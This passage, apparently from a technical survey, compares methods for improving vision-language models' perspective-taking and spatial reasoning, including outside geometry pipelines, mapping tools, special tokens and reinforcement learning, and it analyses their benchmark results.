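In a second experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote its description and then answered from that text alone. It scored 62.7 on questions about relative direction, compared with 50.5 when it answered directly from the video. It could therefore extract a usable layout, but it didn't make full use of one when it answered directly. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained only 3.1 points from TRACE. When it answered from its own text alone, it did better on direction questions if the text left out the camera's path, probably because it had estimated the path badly.

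The gains were smaller on OST-Bench, which asks questions while an observer moves through a scene. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.2 points and MiMo-VL-7B gained 2.4. Gemini 3 Pro's score on one kind of question about the observer's own position fell from 71.4% to 54.3%, although these percentages are consistent with a set of only 35 questions. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* attributes such losses to the description staying fixed while the observer keeps moving.

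The only drawback of instructions is a longer response, so they are worth trying first, especially with a strong model. They help less when the model can't see the layout accurately. Frey's six sets of instructions did not help Qwen2.5-VL-32B recognise rotated landscapes.

### Geometry computed outside the model

Allocentric Perceiver, the method that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, leaves the model very little spatial work. It has five steps.

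1. Find the objects. The model lists the objects in the question, and a detection program looks for them. If a long description such as "light-colored wooden picnic table" finds too little, the system shortens it, then picks the candidate that best matches the full description.
2. Recover their positions. Another program estimates the depth of each pixel and the pose of each camera. The system uses these to place the objects in a single three-dimensional coordinate system.
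3. Pick the frame. The model decides whether the question concerns the camera's viewpoint or someone else's. If it is someone else's, that person or object becomes the origin. A head-pose program finds which way a person faces, and the VLM votes on the direction for other objects. If the question says "standing at the table, facing the door", the line from the table to the door gives the direction.
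4. Transform. The system subtracts the origin and rotates the axes, as in the worked example of the lamp and the chair.
5. Hand back the coordinates. The model receives text without the picture. For the person at the lamp, the text would put the chair at x = −4, z = 1 and explain that negative x means left and positive z means ahead.

The table shows percent accuracy before and after adding the method. The first two rows come from ViewSpatial-Bench and the next three from 3DSRBench. The totals also include other tasks, and guessing would score about 34% on the allocentric total and 35% on the egocentric total.

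| Question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Where is something from the position of a person in the picture? | 35.5 → 48.8 | 45.0 → 52.0 |
| Where is something from an imagined person's position? | 26.2 → 28.9 | 29.1 → 37.4 |
| Is it on the object's left or right? | 35.2 → 51.3 | 44.7 → 66.3 |
| Is it in front of the object or behind it? | 59.5 → 57.7 | 58.4 → 68.8 |
| Which side of one object faces another? | 20.0 → 32.4 | 30.5 → 46.1 |
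| All allocentric (entity-centred) questions | 32.9 → 41.3 | 39.8 → 50.8 |
| All egocentric questions | 52.3 → 54.5 | 52.3 → 60.6 |

The method raised four models' scores by 8.3 to 11.0 percentage points on allocentric questions and by 2.2 to 8.3 on egocentric ones. However, scores fell on some egocentric tasks. For example, InternVL2.5-38B dropped from 65.0% to 60.6% on judging which of two things is closer to an object.

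The left-or-right questions have two options, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B's original score of 35.2% is well below chance, as egocentric bias would predict. Its new score of 51.3% is about chance, so the method removed the bias without making the answers reliable.

#### Wrong headings and wrong frames

The calculation in step 4 is exact, so the errors must come from the other steps. The chair is at a bearing of −76 degrees relative to the person at the lamp, which counts as "left" under ViewSpatial-Bench's eight labels. If the system judged the person to be facing 9 degrees further to their left, the answer would become "front-left". For objects other than people, the VLM chooses among eight facing directions, so even a correct choice can be off by up to 22.5 degrees.

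The system can also pick the wrong frame. Its instructions assign the camera's viewpoint to any question that names no viewpoint. They also assign it to one of their examples, "If you're looking at the counter, where would you find the table?", although the person looking at the counter may not be facing the same way as the camera.

Jang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Keep it SymPL*, give the model a diagram instead of coordinates. Their system also uses outside programs to find the objects' positions and the direction the reference object faces. It then draws the scene from above, with the reference object in the centre facing up the page, and replaces every object with a coloured circle. For a left-or-right question, it might colour the left half of the page yellow and the right half black, so that "Is the dog on the man's left?" becomes a question about whether a circle is in the yellow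 region.

They compared SymPL with Abstract Perspective Change (APC), a 2025 method that Phillip Lee and colleagues describe as mental imagery simulation. APC also rebuilds the scene from another viewpoint, then asks the question as if the model were looking from there. One version gives the model the new positions as numbers, and the other gives it a simple picture. The table shows accuracy in percent on left-or-right questions, where guessing scores about 50%.

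| Method | Object's viewpoint, photographs (3DSRBench) | Object's viewpoint, generated scenes | Camera's viewpoint, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL alone | 36.3 | 48.2 | 86.3 |
| APC, numbers | 77.9 | 47.8 | 49.0 |
| APC, picture | 61.8 | 43.8 | 49.9 |
| SymPL | 79.9 | 69.0 | 89.8 |

APC more than doubled the score on 3DSRBench but reduced the score on camera questions to chance. Jang and colleagues explain that APC mistook the camera's viewpoint for another object's and built the wrong scene. A tester who reported only the 3DSRBench score would have missed the drop.

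SymPL and APC both use a program built to estimate which way objects face, and both did much better on 3DSRBench's left-or-right questions than Allocentric Perceiver with Qwen2.5-VL-7B (51.3%). The exact question sets may differ, but better estimates of facing direction probably explain much of the gap. Wrong estimates were also the most common source of SymPL's remaining errors when Jang and colleagues checked them by hand. They found no case in which the model misread the finished diagram.

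SymPL works on a short list of relations, such as left or right, above or below, and which of two objects is closer, so it suits a robot that handles the same few questions repeatedly. Allocentric Perceiver accepts a wider range of questions but needs a model that can reason reliably from numbers. Both avoid retraining but run several extra programs for every question.

#### Supplying a layout without the viewpoint

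Other systems supply a map and leave the change of viewpoint to the model. Ego3D-VLM, by Gholami and colleagues, uses images from a car's cameras to estimate where objects are and writes their positions into one text map. Gholami and colleagues report average improvements of 12% on multiple-choice questions and 56% on distance estimates. The map is suited to questions that need several cameras at once, but a model asked what is on a pedestrian's left still has to work that out from the map.

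*World2Mind* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a mapping tool that a model can call when needed. The model names the relevant objects, and the tool reconstructs the scene and returns each object's centre, outline, orientation and height as text. It can also return a map of walkable areas. Because reconstructions contain errors, the model has to collect evidence from the video, the text and the map separately, then check them for conflicts before answering.

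The paper's headline gain of 5% to 18% is in percentage points and covers three models, not GPT-5.2 alone. The table gives scores without and with the tool. The VSI-Bench scores come from a sample of 392 questions, about 50 per task, so differences of a few points in the middle rows mean little.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all tasks | 46.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 56.0 | 55.2 → 61.0 |
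| Relative direction | 40.7 → 41.1 | 47.2 → 62.7 | 44.8 → 67.7 |
| Relative distance | 42.0 → 64.0 | 40.0 → 64.0 | 54.0 → 62.0 |
| Object size | 67.5 → 63.3 | 62.1 → 67.3 | 71.3 → 57.7 |
| MindCube | 49.9 → 54.6 | 48.5 → 62.9 | 75.1 → 81.6 |

All three models improved on relative distance, which requires only the layout, but GPT-5.2 hardly improved on relative direction, which also requires a change of viewpoint. GPT-5.2 may therefore have trouble changing viewpoint even when it has a map, while the other two models could use the map for both tasks. Gemini 3 Pro lost 13.5 points on object size, perhaps because it used the tool's measurements instead of its own better estimates.

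A tool like this is a good choice when questions vary and the model is strong enough to notice a bad reconstruction, but not when the task requires precise measurements.

### New tokens for position and direction

Leonard and Murray added special tokens to LLaVA-1.5-13B's vocabulary and trained it to produce them before answering. Embodiment tokens give the positions of a person's shoulders and hips in the picture, followed by one of eight facing directions. If the right shoulder appears to the right of the left one, the person is facing away from the camera. Rotation tokens give the position and facing direction of both the reference object and the object to locate, so they also work for animals and chairs. As a control, they trained other copies of the model to write the same information in ordinary words.

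The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over answering at once and reasoning first. The photographs differ slightly between the two kinds of token, so the original model has two scores on the aligned photographs.

| Test | Original model | Embodiment tokens | Rotation tokens | Rotation information in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated figures, aligned | 100 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Generated figures, unaligned | 0 | 95 | 80 | 80 |
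| Toy bricks, aligned | 100 | 100 | 87 | 91 |
| Toy bricks, unaligned | 27 | 78 | 87 | 84 |
| Photographs, aligned | 83 or 80 | 58 | 65 | 75 |
| Photographs, unaligned | 14 | 86 | 91 | 87 |

The unaligned scores rose sharply on all three tests, including the generated figures and toy bricks, which look nothing like the training photographs. The model had therefore learned something more general than the appearance of those photographs. But accuracy on the aligned photographs fell, and a model that had merely learned to swap left and right more often would show both changes. Each set has only 10 to 12 aligned photographs, so the fall amounts to two or three pictures, and a larger test would be needed to tell whether this is all the model learned.

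Leonard and Murray's results for rotation don't support their claim that the model needs dedicated tokens to overcome its bias fully, because the version in words did about as well. On 45 questions from 3DSRBench, which include animals and furniture, the rotation tokens and the version in words both scored 62%, up from 40%. Embodiment tokens reached only 54%, since they describe human bodies. The improvement probably came from learning to state positions and facing directions before answering, whether in tokens or in words.

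This remedy needs access to the model's weights and about 20,000 training examples, most of which teach the model to produce the tokens. After training, the model runs without outside programs, so the remedy suits a small model that has to respond quickly. The tokens describe positions in the flat picture, so the model will still go wrong when the answer depends on depth.

### Training on spatial questions

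Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on about 43,000 questions made for the training, and report a 46.24% improvement on ViewSpatial-Bench. That figure is in percentage points: the score rose from about 36% to 82%. A relative gain of 46.24% would have raised it only to about 52%.

The training questions were of the same five types as the test questions, so the model may have learned the format along with the skill. Such gains may not carry over to other tests, as happened with SenseNova-SI-1.1, a 7-billion-parameter model that SenseTime trained on a wide range of spatial questions. Wang and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from. On ViewSpatial-Bench's questions about an imagined person's position, it scored 52.9%, up from 26.2%. On 3DSRBench's left-or-right questions, it scored 34.8% against the original's 35.2%, so it was as biased as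 before. Its egocentric average also fell by 3.4 points. By contrast, RoboBrain2.0-32B, a model trained for robots, gained 4.8 points on egocentric questions and lost 1.0 on allocentric ones.

#### Rewarding correct maps

Reinforcement learning has a model try many answers and makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In *Dense Reward for Multi-View 3D Reasoning with Global Maps and Local Views*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (June 2026) reward some intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Their model draws a map of the scene, chooses which pictures to consult, redraws the scene from those viewpoints and then answers. It earns extra reward if its first map resembles one built by outside vision programs, and if it consults the right pictures in the right order.

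The model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, rose from 37.8% to 66.5% on MindCube. The gain came in stages:

| Training | MindCube accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Examples with answers only | 51.7 |
| Examples that also show the maps and the pictures to consult | 62.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding the answer and its format | 63.8 |
| The same, also rewarding the map | 64.9 |
| The same, also rewarding the choice of pictures | 66.5 |

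The reward for a correct map added 1.1 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5 points. In the examples stage, teaching the model only to draw the map gave 52.8%, about the same as teaching it only the answers. Teaching it only which pictures to consult gave 58.2%. This small model may therefore have had more trouble finding the relevant picture than building a layout.

The gains only partly carried over to other benchmarks. On four VSI-Bench tasks, the average rose from 30.4% to 37.1%, but the score on direction questions was 46.6%, still below the 47.9% from always giving the most common answer. On BLINK's multi-view questions, the score rose from 42.1% to 56.4%. Those questions have two options, and the percentages are consistent with a set of 133, so 56.4% could be the result of guessing.

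*OmniView-Space* (July 2026) rewards a model for drawing maps in the frame the question requires. Outside programs reconstruct the scene and redraw it around a camera, an object or a chosen direction. The 4-billion-parameter model first learns to call these programs, then to draw the maps itself. It earns the map reward only when its answer is also correct, so it isn't rewarded for good maps that it doesn't use. A drawn map worked better than a list of coordinates on MindCube, but 10,000 of the training questions came from MindCube. Benchmarks that such a system didn't train on are a fairer test of it.

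#### Training a model to use a mapping tool

In *AlloSpatial*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models to call World2Mind and check its output, and compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 28.3% on MindCube and 45.1 on VSI-Bench. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its MindCube score to 53.9% but lowered its VSI-Bench score to 43.1. The full method reached 69.1% and 53.5. More than half of the MindCube gain therefore required no map, while the VSI-Bench gain came almost entirely from the tool and the training to use it.

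The VSI-Bench test used only seven frames per video, and the trained model's advantage over the untrained model narrowed as the number of frames increased. The trained 8-billion-parameter model improved from 44.1 to 64.1 on relative direction but fell from 40.2 to 26.0 on absolute distance. Ruan and colleagues attribute the difficulty with exact numbers to errors in the reconstruction.

Training is worthwhile when an application asks many similar questions and can't run outside programs each time, or when a small model can't use such programs reliably. A developer should hold out a test that uses a different question format and scores egocentric and allocentric questions separately. Reordering the pictures is also a good check, because it often changed the answers of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

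### What success with outside geometry shows

The staged questions that distinguish a wrong frame from a failed transformation can also help in choosing a remedy. Each row of the table includes the help given in the rows above it.

| Help added to the picture | If the score jumps here, the model probably lacked | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Whose viewpoint the question means | The right choice of frame | Clearer wording or instructions |
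| Which way that person faces | An accurate heading | A program that estimates facing direction |
| Where the objects are, in the camera's frame | An accurate or usable layout | A mapping tool |
| Where the objects are, in the person's frame | The transformation | Outside geometry, or training |

Allocentric Perceiver goes straight to the last row. Its gains are consistent with a missing transformation, but they could also come from the positions, the heading or the separate frame-choosing step that it supplies. Better evidence for a missing transformation comes from the experiment by Sun, Xiao and colleagues, in which Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking was given the objects' true positions and still couldn't reliably convert them.

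Neither result proves that a model has no layout of its own. A model may have one and still do better with an external layout, which may just be more accurate or easier to use. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, answered direction questions better from its own written description than directly from the video. LLaVA-1.5-13B may be another example. Leonard and Murray found units inside the original model whose activity changed smoothly as the figure turned, even though the model got every unaligned question about those figures wrong. They tested each unit separately and accepted a 5% chance of a false positive, so some of these units are probably flukes.

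Wang and colleagues also tried returning the picture to the model at the last step. This changed the average score by only about 1.5 points, so the model was answering almost entirely from the supplied coordinates. The experiment therefore shows how the model uses a correct layout that someone else has transformed, but it gives little evidence about whether the model had formed a layout from the picture.
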